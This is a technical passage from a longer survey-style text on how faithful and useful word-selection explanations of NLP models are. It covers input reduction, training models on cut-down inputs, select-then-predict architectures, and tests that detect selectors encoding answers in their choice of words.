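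Reducing the Tesla question would leave only "did", and the model would keep its answer with a confidence of 0.95. The model's confidence matches how often it is right, so it isn't overconfident. A second model trained on the same data would probably give the same answer. A heatmap that coloured only "did" would be a faithful explanation, because the answer depended on nothing else in the question.

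But no one would accept "did" as a reason to believe that Tesla spent the money on his experiments. A reader who knew about the writers' habit could use it to work out the answer, but would be relying on a fact about the writers, not about Tesla. If we added a sentence about Tesla's later work on Long Island to the end of the passage, the model's answer would change, even though the correct answer would stay the same.

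A real dataset, *ARCT*, comes fairly close to this. A model has to choose which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. Niven and Kao, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), found that "not" appeared in just one of the two statements in 64% of cases, and that choosing that statement was right in 61% of those cases. Relying on this word and guessing on the rest gives about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing alone. "Is", "do" and "are" were weaker clues. Niven and Kao also report that their models exploited such clues.

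When a model works like this, improving the explanation method can't make the explanation sensible. Carter and colleagues argue that a faithful method should output nonsense, and that a method designed to match people's expectations may mislead them into thinking the model works as intended.

The two explanations also call for different fixes. In the imaginary dataset, training the model to be unsure about "did" would remove a useful clue, and its accuracy on new questions by the same writers would fall unless it learned to use the rest of the question. It would be better to collect questions from people without the habit. If "did" predicts nothing in the real SQuAD, training the model to be less confident about it should not reduce accuracy on full questions.

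## Training models on cut-down inputs

Ordinary training leaves out cut-down inputs, so an obvious remedy is to include some. It is harder to decide what the model should learn to do with them. Feng and colleagues retrained their models to be as unsure as possible about reduced inputs, because people could make little sense of them. Other researchers train a model to give the best answer that the remaining words allow, even if that answer is confident. Both aims call for low confidence when the only word left is "did". But when "man riding" is left, next to a picture of a man on an elephant, the first aim still calls for low confidence, while the second calls for a confident answer.

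### Rewarding the model for being unsure

Feng and colleagues started from their trained models and ran input reduction on every training example. Where beam search found several equally short versions of an input, they kept all of them. They then trained the models further to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is ordinary training on full inputs x with correct answers y. The second runs over the reduced inputs x̃, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and λ sets the weight of this term. The second sum doesn't use correct answers, so it improves only when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The original SNLI model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.706 on "dancing". If it split the rest equally between the other two labels, its entropy was about 1.17 bits. The new training pushes that entropy towards the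 three-label maximum of 1.58 bits.

Training alternated between two batches of full inputs and two batches of reduced inputs. Each sum had its own optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the model's weights. λ was only 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. But both optimisers were Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor like λ largely cancels out. The entropy term therefore probably had more influence than such a small λ would normally give it.

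Pereyra and colleagues had earlier rewarded entropy in a model's predictions on ordinary inputs from the start of training, to help the model generalise. Feng and colleagues rewarded it only on reduced inputs, so a model could stay confident about full questions.

| Task | Words left before retraining | Words left after | Full-input accuracy before | Full-input accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
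| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer on all three tasks. The steady accuracy supports overconfidence, rather than regularities in the dataset, as the explanation. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model could learn to treat a two-word question as a special case and still use the same regularity in full questions.

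The simplest special case a model could learn is a rule such as "be unsure about anything very short". Feng and colleagues also retrained models on inputs cut at random to the same lengths as the reduced ones, which would have taught that rule equally well. This improved neither accuracy on full inputs nor the length of the reduced inputs. So the particular words that input reduction finds seem to matter, probably because they make the model overconfident. However, the comparison judged the reduced inputs only by length, and no people read them.

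Some reduced inputs make much more sense after retraining. In one SQuAD passage, the Broncos beat the Pittsburgh Steelers in the divisional round and then the New England Patriots in the AFC Championship game. Before retraining, the question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" shrank to "Who the defeat the", which leaves out the game. After retraining, it shrank to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a reader can answer from the passage.

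The Tesla question is now cut down to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence on the shortened question is 0.52 instead of 0.91. "Two man is dancing on the street" becomes "two man dancing", which keeps the detail that contradicts the premise, that there are two men. "What color is the flower?" loses only "the".

### How much people gained

Feng and colleagues repeated their crowd-worker test on the retrained models. The last column below shows the share of the gap between the old reduced inputs and the full inputs that retraining closed. On SQuAD, for instance, people gained 51.61 − 31.72 = 19.89 points out of a possible 80.58 − 31.72 = 48.86.

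| Task | Full input | Reduced, before | Reduced, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 | 41% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 | 10% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 | none (fell) |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 | 21% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 | 32% |

If each score comes from 200 independent answers, two scores can differ by nine or ten points by chance. By that rough standard, the gains on SQuAD and VQA are real, but the three changes on SNLI could be noise.

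The score on neutral examples may have fallen because the fragments were clearer, since confused people tend to choose "neutral". The sum of the three SNLI scores, which is 100 for pure guessing, rose from 140.92 to 146.77. People therefore kept 43% of their advantage over guessing, a small gain from 38%.

SNLI may have improved least because it has only three labels. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 is almost as uncertain as possible, but its top label may still be the original one, in which case input reduction continues. A SQuAD model that spreads its probability over thousands of spans is much more likely to change its top span.

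The greater length of the new reduced inputs probably explains part of the gains. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how well people answer from inputs cut at random to the same lengths, but they did repeat the preference test with new random cuts of those lengths.

| Task | Preferred to random, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| SNLI, entailment | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.64 | 58.94 |
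| SNLI, contradiction | 49.87 | 56.92 |
| VQA | 61.60 | 61.88 |

On SQuAD, people now clearly preferred the reduced questions to random ones of the same length, so the reduced questions have better-chosen words as well as more of them. On entailment, people no longer leaned towards the random cuts, but they didn't clearly prefer the reduced inputs either. On VQA, the preference did not change while accuracy rose by 11 points, so length might explain more of the gain there, although the questions grew by only about half a word.

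Feng and colleagues' method treats every reduced input as unanswerable, but people got 60.60% of the reduced contradictions right even before retraining. If the training set contained fragments like "sleeping" or "man riding", the model was trained to treat them as unanswerable, just like "did".

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) used a similar entropy term on text classifiers that were too confident about invalid inputs. It also tried two other remedies, one of which treats an input as invalid if the model's highest probability falls below a threshold. This can work when the model is less confident on invalid inputs than on valid ones, as those classifiers were. It would catch few of the original reduced inputs, because the models were about as confident on them as on full inputs.

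The other remedy adds an "invalid" label and trains the model to choose it for cut-down inputs. In principle, this would suit input reduction well, because the procedure would stop as soon as "invalid" became the top prediction. An even spread of probability over the ordinary labels always leaves one of them slightly ahead, so the procedure could continue.

### Rewarding the best answer from what is left

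Hase and colleagues took the other approach, which they call counterfactual training. They add a second copy of every example to each training batch, keeping only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the copy's words. The copy has the same correct answer as the original, so a model given two or three words from a contradictory SNLI pair is still trained to answer "contradiction".

This lowered accuracy slightly. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.84% to 85.08%, and the average loss over six datasets was 0.7 points. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on a dataset of medical trial reports, and accuracy on one dataset rose by 0.06 points. The margin of error on SNLI is about 0.7 points either way, so that loss alone is weak evidence of a real drop, but accuracy fell on five of the six datasets.

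In return, the SNLI models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words. The method of removing words also mattered much less. Deleting words, masking them and blocking the model's attention to them now gave nearly the same accuracy. Hase and colleagues report only one significant difference, of 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of the words removed. After this training, claims that certain words are "enough" should therefore depend less on how the other words are removed.

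Explanations often scored worse after models were trained on cut-down inputs, including on SNLI, though sufficiency improved slightly on yes/no questions about passages. Hase and colleagues argue that the lower scores are no reason to prefer the ordinary model, because its better scores come partly from its erratic confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Masked fine-tuning, from Madsen and colleagues, varies the amount of missing text more widely. Half of each batch stays whole. Each example in the other half gets its own masking rate, drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and mask tokens replace that share of its words. Madsen and colleagues trained two sizes of RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets, with five runs each. They report no loss of accuracy on whole inputs, and accuracy rose slightly on some tasks.

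The unmasked half of the training examples is essential, because when every example had masked words, accuracy on whole inputs fell and training often failed to converge. Even with the unmasked half, masked fine-tuning of the larger model failed in up to three of the five runs on two artificial question-answering datasets. Masked fine-tuning also needed more passes through the data, up to about twice as many.

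Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy, but this doesn't show that it is better than counterfactual training, because the two studies used different models and amounts of data. Hase and colleagues used BERT and at most 50,000 SNLI pairs for their accuracy comparison, while Madsen and colleagues used RoBERTa and nearly 550,000. A smaller training set may make it harder for a model to learn a second task without losing accuracy.

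Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs had become familiar to the model. They recorded the model's internal activity on held-out examples, some of them masked, and checked whether new masked inputs produced activity within the usual range. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning passed this test consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't prove the inputs are familiar, because it means only that the test found no difference.

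Removing words measures their importance better in a model trained on cut-down inputs than in an ordinary one. On film-review sentences, Madsen and colleagues masked the most important words first and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall from random masking. The average extra fall was 51.6 points when the words were ranked by leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, and 12.2 when they were ranked by a simple gradient. The comparison is not quite even, because leave-one-out separates words that support the answer from words that oppose it and this gradient measure doesn't. There is no matching figure for an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues consider the test invalid for such a model because the masked inputs would be unlike its training data.

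These studies mostly cut a different part of the input than Feng and colleagues did. In datasets with a question and a passage, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question. Madsen and colleagues measured importance only for the words of SNLI's premise, not its hypothesis. They consider it senseless to mask the question when the task is to answer it from a document. They may be right, but we can't tell from their results what a model trained this way would do with the question "did".

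### A network that marks its own words

Bassan and colleagues object to random cutting because it gives no basis for deciding which words to hide or how many. It may hide the word that matters, such as the "not" in a hypothesis, while the model is still trained to give the original answer. In their alternative, sufficient subset training, the network selects the words itself.

The network has two outputs that share most of its layers. One is the usual answer. The other gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and the words that score at least 0.5 form the set S. The network then reads the input a second time with everything outside S replaced, either by mask tokens or by random words. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

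loss = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

L_pred is the ordinary loss for the correct answer on the full input. L_faith is the same kind of loss on the second reading, but its target is the network's own answer from the first reading, right or wrong. L_card adds up the word scores, so it falls when the network marks fewer words. The network could mark every word if L_card were missing, since S would then always be enough, and it could mark none if L_faith were missing. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and searched for a good value of ξ, the weight on size.

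On SNLI, full-input accuracy fell by 0.32 points with mask tokens as the replacement and by 0.61 with random words. The marked words were enough to preserve the network's answer in about 95% of cases with either replacement. But there were about eight marked words per sentence pair with mask tokens and eleven with random words, compared with two or three for SIS and Anchors.

Marking the words takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with 23 seconds for SIS, because the network does it while making its prediction. Training takes about twice as much computing, since the network processes everything twice.

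The size of the sets for random words may simply reflect the scores' random starting values. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues lowered ξ, which controls the pressure to keep sets small, towards zero, and the marked share settled at 50%. They believe that with almost no such pressure, the scores stayed near their starting values, about half of which were above 0.5. The sets for random words were also close to half the input, at 53.69% on SNLI and 49.7% on film reviews. Perhaps these tasks do need half the words, but a comparison with random sets of the same size would help to rule out the effect of the starting values.

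The one worked example in Bassan and colleagues' main text looks sensible. For a negative film review, the network trained with random words marked phrases such as "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". The network trained with mask tokens marked scattered words, including "off" and "Don't". Random replacements might include praise, so the first network had to keep stronger evidence.

Accuracy sometimes fell more on images. It dropped by 1.96 points on small photographs of ten classes and by 4.7 points on ImageNet, where the network kept only 0.46% of each picture. Bassan and colleagues note that lowering the weights on the other two loss terms would restore the accuracy but might make the explanations worse.

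### Where the two aims part

Masked training, as in the two methods that cut words at random, has a precise target. Suppose that the same cut-down input turns up many times in training, and that a share p of those cases have the answer "yes" and the rest "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. The lowest possible loss therefore comes from a confidence that equals the share of "yes" answers. Random cutting ignores both the meaning of the words and the answer, so that share is simply

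P(answer | remaining words)

or how likely the answer is for someone who knows only what is left. Real models get there only roughly, since most fragments appear once or never and the model must generalise from similar ones.

After its first cut, the Broncos question is "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ?" The passage gives a practice site for each of two teams. If people ask about both teams equally often, the right probabilities are 0.5 for Stanford University and 0.5 for San Jose State. The entropy is then 0.693 nats, or one bit. This is the maximum for two answers, so entropy training and masked training both train the model toward the same output.

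They agree only if we count just those two answers. A SQuAD model can choose any span, and its entropy keeps rising as it moves probability to spans like "stayed at the". Enough entropy training would make the model stop favoring the two places, even though the cut-down question still makes clear that the answer must be one of them.

Suppose a VQA question about a picture of a man on an elephant has been cut to "man riding", and the answer is "yes" for nine out of ten full questions that reduce to these two words. The tenth might be "is the man riding a horse". Masked training trains the model towards probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", which have an entropy of 0.325 nats. Entropy training still trains it towards 0.5 for each.

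| Probability of "yes" | Average loss when "yes" is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |

Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss 0.368 nats higher than the best possible prediction, and higher than the overconfident 0.99 gives. In this case, entropy training replaces a well-founded 0.9 with unjustified uncertainty.

The better target for condition (B) depends on where the 0.9 comes from. If the picture and the two words make "yes" the natural guess, a person would guess it too, and entropy training discourages a good short explanation. But the 0.9 might come from a habit of the question writers, as when SNLI's writers used "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. Masked training rewards a model for learning such habits, and input reduction could then leave a word that statistically justifies the model's confidence but gives a reader no reason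 for the answer.

The same disagreement appears when no words are left. Madsen and colleagues check that a model given fully masked inputs does at least as well as always choosing the most common answer. In a yes/no dataset where that answer is right 62% of the time, masked training should lead the model to give it a probability of 0.62 when the input is fully masked. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a separate network to mask words for a classifier whose weights stay fixed, and needs that classifier to give the possible answers roughly equal probabilities when the text is blank or fully masked. In SNLI, where the labels are about equally common, a model could meet both requirements on a fully blank pair.

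### Random cuts and chosen cuts

Hase and colleagues would have liked to train on the cut-down inputs that explanation methods produce, since the model will be given those inputs later. They tried this to a limited extent, for example only in the last pass through the data, and ran into three problems. Each update to the model can change which words an explanation selects, so the training examples keep changing. Finding explanations during training can take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. The resulting models also sometimes scored much like ordinary ones, which suggests that they handled missing words less well than models trained on random cuts.

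Such a model also learns something different. For example, a training set might contain 300 questions about the Tesla passage, all of the same length and all containing "did". A hundred ask what Tesla spent the money on, a hundred ask how much Astor invested, and a hundred ask what Astor wanted Tesla to develop. Random cutting reduces questions to just "did" equally often in each group, so the model learns to give each answer a probability of one third when it sees only that word.

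Now let a network pick the words. Suppose it leaves "did" for 90 of the questions about spending and for 5 in each of the other groups. Among the 100 inputs that now read "did", 90 have the answer "Colorado Springs experiments", and a model trained on them should learn a confidence of 0.9. The word still says nothing about spending. The choice of word gives away the answer, which is encoding, and in symbols

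P(answer | remaining words, network chose them) ≠ P(answer | remaining words)

Sufficient subset training is exposed to this leak because the same network picks the words and then has to reproduce its own answer from them. Its 95% measures the network's agreement with itself and doesn't show that the marked words would lead anyone else to the answer. Feng and colleagues also trained on words that a network had helped to choose, but they avoided the leak because they attached no answer to the reduced inputs and rewarded only uncertain predictions on them.

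Random cuts can easily miss the fragments that a model handles badly. An 11-word question contains 55 pairs of words. If a model is badly overconfident about only one pair, cutting the question to two random words produces that pair less than 2% of the time, while input reduction is designed to search for it. A model can therefore handle random cuts well on average and still fail on the fragments that a search finds. This may be why random cuts didn't help Feng and colleagues' models.

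Recent work has mostly taken other approaches. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces individual words with a "redacted" marker to find the one that most affects the model's answer, then trains the model to produce explanations built around that word. The training loss covers only the explanations, so the model is not directly trained to answer from a cut-down input.

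*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applies sufficient explanations to another field. It notes that most research looks for the smallest sufficient set because smaller sets are widely believed to be easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues' test on film reviews gives some reason to doubt that belief. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) returns to finding minimal sets after training, with proofs, but for networks that add up a separate contribution from each input feature, which BERT does not do.

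Of the groups that retrained models on cut-down text, only Feng and colleagues tested whether people could use the results. Hase and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues relied on automatic measures, and Madsen and colleagues say that usefulness to people is a separate question that needs experiments with people. The missing experiment could be as simple as applying masked training to the questions in SQuAD, running input reduction on the resulting model, and asking people to answer from the reduced questions and from random cuts of the same length.

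## Models that answer only from selected evidence

Input reduction cuts down the input of a model that normally reads all of it, whereas a select-then-predict model always answers from cut-down text. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks some of the words. Another, the predictor, receives only those words and gives the answer, so they look like a ready-made explanation.

### Training a selector

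Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair of networks to predict star ratings from beer reviews. The training data had ratings but no marks showing which words mattered. Each training step works like this:

1. The selector gives every word in the review a probability of staying.
2. A random draw with those probabilities decides whether each word stays, yes or no.
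3. The predictor reads the words that stay and predicts the rating.
4. Both networks adjust to lower a cost, which is the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the selection.

Without the penalty, the selector could pass on the whole review. Its formula is

penalty = λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches

The penalty is λ₁ for each kept word plus λ₂ for each switch, which is a place where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. Scattered words therefore get a larger penalty than a phrase with the same number of words. On the beer reviews, λ₂ was twice λ₁. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" has six words and a switch at each end, so its penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 10λ₁. Six scattered words have twelve switches, so their penalty is 30λ₁.

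For ratings of a beer's appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words in the reviews, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. The predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a network that used the full reviews. However, Lei and colleagues simply assume that a short selection is interpretable.

The yes/no draw makes training difficult because networks learn from gradients, and a yes/no choice has no useful gradient. If the selector raises the probability of "delicious" from 0.60 to 0.61, the predictor will usually receive the same text, so the loss doesn't change.

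The average cost over all possible selections does change smoothly, but a review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few selections and use the identity

gradient of the average cost = average of (cost × gradient of log p(z | x))

where p(z | x) is the probability of selection z for input x. Training makes expensive selections less likely and cheap ones more likely. The estimate is right on average but noisy. If a cheap selection happens to contain "delicious" and "of", both words get the credit.

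### What the selection costs in accuracy

The 2021 survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* lists the difficulty of training both networks together as a drawback of the original design. Jain, Pinter and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) by training the parts separately. Their method, FRESH, starts with an ordinary model that reads the full text. It uses attention or gradients from that model to score each word's importance, then applies a simple rule to keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span. Finally, it trains a new predictor on the kept text alone.

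Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with joint training, which they call "end-to-end", using BERT-based networks for both. The table below shows scores for the better of two versions of joint training and the best of four versions of FRESH. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
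| Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

FRESH lost only one point on MultiRC when given a fifth of the passage, but nine points on the short SST sentences. Joint training was also erratic, with the same method scoring from 0.47 to 0.84 on SST depending on its random start. A small drop in score can also mean a large increase in the error rate. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that going from 0.95 to 0.87 on movie reviews means 160% more errors.

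The MultiRC result doesn't directly apply to the Broncos or Tesla questions, because FRESH shortens only the passage, while Feng and colleagues shortened only the question.

People also tried to answer from the selections, on 100 examples from each of two datasets. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans, 65% with random spans of the same length and 87% with the sentences that other people had marked. With so few examples, the four-point difference between FRESH's spans and random ones could easily be chance. The predictor had kept nearly all of its score on FRESH's spans, even though they were hardly more useful to people than random ones. On movie reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's spans and 84% with random ones.

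In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) accept that models limited to short selections tend to be less accurate, and try to better manage the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Their selector keeps or drops whole sentences. An information bottleneck objective rewards a selection for how informative it is about the answer and penalizes it for how much of the input it keeps. The designer sets a target, called a prior, such as a 20% chance of keeping each sentence.

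The usual penalty for departing from such a target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With a target of 20%, the penalty is zero for a sentence with a 20% chance of being kept, 1.15 nats for one with a 90% chance, and 0.22 nats for one with no chance. This penalty therefore also discourages selecting too little, whereas the length penalty is lowest when nothing is selected.

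### The code between selector and predictor

Jain and colleagues call their explanations faithful by construction because the predictor, however complex, can't use a word it never received. This guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the full text, and nothing guarantees that it picks words for their meaning.

A selector for SNLI could work out the right label from both full sentences, then keep only the word "a" for entailment, only "the" for contradiction, and nothing for neutral. The predictor would soon learn this code. If every hypothesis contained both words and the selector were always right, the two networks would score 100% with at most one word per example and almost no length penalty. For the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch", the explanation would be "The", which is faithful by the usual definition but useless to a reader.

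This is encoding, which differs from a regularity in the dataset. In the imaginary version of SQuAD where "did" signalled the last phrase of the passage, the word itself predicted the answer. Here "the" may be equally common under all three labels, and it predicts "contradiction" only because the selector chose it.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favour selections that encode the answer. Their theorem assumes that the input fully determines the answer and that there are at least as many words as possible answers. The best solution under a length penalty then keeps at most one word. The proof assigns each answer its own position in the input, so the predictor can identify the answer from the position of the remaining word. SNLI meets the second condition, with three labels and about 21 words per pair. Since one label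 can have an empty selection, the code needs only two thirds of a word per pair on average when the labels are equally common.

This behaviour also appeared in a trained system. L2X, an existing joint method, classified handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy, although one pixel carries almost no information about which digit it came from. A network given the full image reached 97.8%.

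Text models may also pass the answer through the pattern of selected words, but the evidence is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a select-then-predict model's answer from the positions of the kept and dropped words, without the words themselves. When the selector and predictor were trained together on long film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For FRESH, it was right 54% of the time. FRESH's selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so the two can't learn a shared code, but the selector uses importance scores from a model that has already predicted an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the predictors could have used the pattern, but the test doesn't prove that they did.

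### Encoding with sensible words

People can at least easily notice a nonsensical code. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a review that calls a film interesting, mentions that it is about the history of Iran, and says the writer was "only disappointed" that it was so short. Their imaginary selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also learned to imitate people's choice of words to mark, and people avoid marking "Iran". It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative".

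A reader who sees "disappointed" would give the same answer as the model and find the explanation reasonable. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the model answer "positive", which the reader would have no reason to expect from the explanation. Condition (B) tests whether a person succeeds with the selected words, so meeting it doesn't show that the whole system used those words as its reason.

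Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a formal definition of encoding that covers both kinds of case: the selector's choice reveals something about the answer that the words alone don't. They illustrate it with three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. When c is 1, the answer y matches a 90% of the time. When c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector looks at c and then shows only the coin that matters. If it shows a = 1, then

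P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(y = 1 | a = 1, the selector chose a) = 0.90

The extra 0.20 comes from c, which the explanation leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the heart scan omits the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

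### Catching it

Jethani and colleagues test for encoding with a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. It trains on inputs in which every feature has an even chance of being kept, regardless of the answer, so it has no code to learn. This is similar to masked training, which cuts words at random, and EVAL-X also approximates P(answer | remaining words). Given only "the", it would predict contradiction with roughly the usual probability. On the digits, its accuracy differed greatly from that of the methods' own predictors.

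| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is close to guessing when there are ten digits. INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor also trains on randomly cut inputs, so the selector can succeed only by choosing pixels that are informative in themselves. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next best method had 2.29. These tests used images and artificial data, so they don't show how well REAL-X works on text.

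EVAL-X can miss subtler encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a limit on explanation length can make that score unattainable. In the coin example, an explanation's EVAL-X score is the average log probability that the evaluator gives to the true answer, and scores closer to zero are better.

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | Score |
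|---|---|---|
| c, always | no | −0.69 |
| a, always | no | −0.61 |
| a or b, whichever matters | yes | −0.44 |
| c and whichever of a or b matters | no | −0.33 |

The encoding explanation does better than the honest one when only one coin may be shown, but worse when two are allowed, because the honest explanation can then include c. Keeping explanations short, which is supposed to make them readable, can therefore reward hiding part of the reason.

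A test on the words left out does no better here, because the encoding explanation gets a perfect score. Once the selector has removed the coin that matters, the other two contain no information about the answer.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations for movie reviews by taking a model's predicted label and choosing words that tend to go with it. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these ten-token explanations, even though the words were chosen without any information about how the model reached that label.

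Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much information the choice of words adds beyond the words themselves. That measure is zero only when there is no encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits in the coin example. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They also used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models wrote for the sentiment of movie reviews.

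Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, predict-select-verify. The model first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for words that support this answer, and a final step checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Because the model answers before the selector runs, the selector can't influence the answer or lower accuracy.

But input reduction follows nearly the same steps, and "did" passes the final check for the Tesla question. The check only shows that the words are enough for the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce the risk of selecting such words by including randomly cut inputs in training and by looking for words that explain why the model chose one answer over another.

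### Replacing the text with a list of facts

Boufouss and colleagues restrict the evidence differently. Their classifier for natural language inference receives only a list of simple subject-relation-object triples, such as "park AtLocation outdoors", instead of sentences.

Their example has the premise "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches" and the hypothesis "The children are outdoors." A language model first splits each sentence into minimal statements:

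- Two young girls are playing soccer.
- The girls are in a park.
- The coach of the girls watches the girls.
- The children are outdoors.

Another language model turns each statement into relations, using a fixed list of 28 relation types. The premise becomes eight relations, including "girl CapableOf play" and "play AtLocation park". The hypothesis becomes one relation, "child AtLocation outdoors". Neither "child" nor "outdoors" appears in the premise's relations, so the system searches ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, for links between the two sets of relations. It adds "girl IsA child", "park AtLocation outdoors" and "soccer AtLocation park".

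The classifier, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, predicts "entailment" from these twelve relations. A person can follow the argument too: the girls play in a park, girls are children, and parks are outdoors.

Boufouss and colleagues define the "price of interpretability" as the accuracy lost when the same classifier gets relations instead of text. Their harder test, ANLI, has three rounds of hypotheses that people wrote to fool strong models.

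| Test set | Text | Relations only | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 points |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 points |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 points |

The model trained on relations keeps 97% of the text model's advantage over guessing on SNLI, but only 54 to 63% on ANLI. Guessing would score about a third. The loss on SNLI is uncertain, because the text model was trained only once and scores from the three runs on relations varied by over a point. The losses on ANLI are too large for this variation to explain.

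Boufouss and colleagues added about 600,000 training pairs from two other datasets to test whether the classifier just needed more training on an unfamiliar format. Accuracy on ANLI rose by an average of only 0.6 points, and they conclude that the relations themselves leave out necessary information. For instance, "since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same relation, comparisons such as "taller than" have no relation of their own, and "X believes that Y" loses the belief.

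This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the limits of the format from the language models' extraction errors. The model that splits sentences got stuck in repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the clean-up may have dropped facts. Training the classifier more wouldn't fix either problem.

Giving the classifier both text and relations raised its SNLI accuracy to 92.1%, half a point above text alone. Each figure comes from one run, so the gain may be due to chance. Including the text also defeats the purpose of limiting the classifier to selected evidence, because it can then answer without using the relations.

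### What an auditor can check

When the classifier's input contains only relations, a person can check all of it line by line. They can check whether each statement follows from its sentence, whether each relation follows from its statement, and whether the added facts are true and relevant. If a line is wrong, they can correct it and run the classifier again.

The design also makes a learned code unlikely. The language model that writes the relations receives one statement at a time, never the premise and hypothesis together, so it can't determine the pair's label. It also gets no training signal from the classifier. The ConceptNet search uses both sentences but follows fixed rules.

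The list still doesn't show how the classifier used it. A version of the system without any ConceptNet facts scored 89.5% on SNLI, compared with 89.2% for the matching run with them. The classifier can apparently do without such facts on most pairs, even though "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors" seem to make up the whole argument here. It may have learned from its general training that girls are children, in which case part of the reason for its answer is in its weights and not on the list. Or it may rely on clues in the hypothesis, since a word like "sleeping" remains after the conversion into relations.

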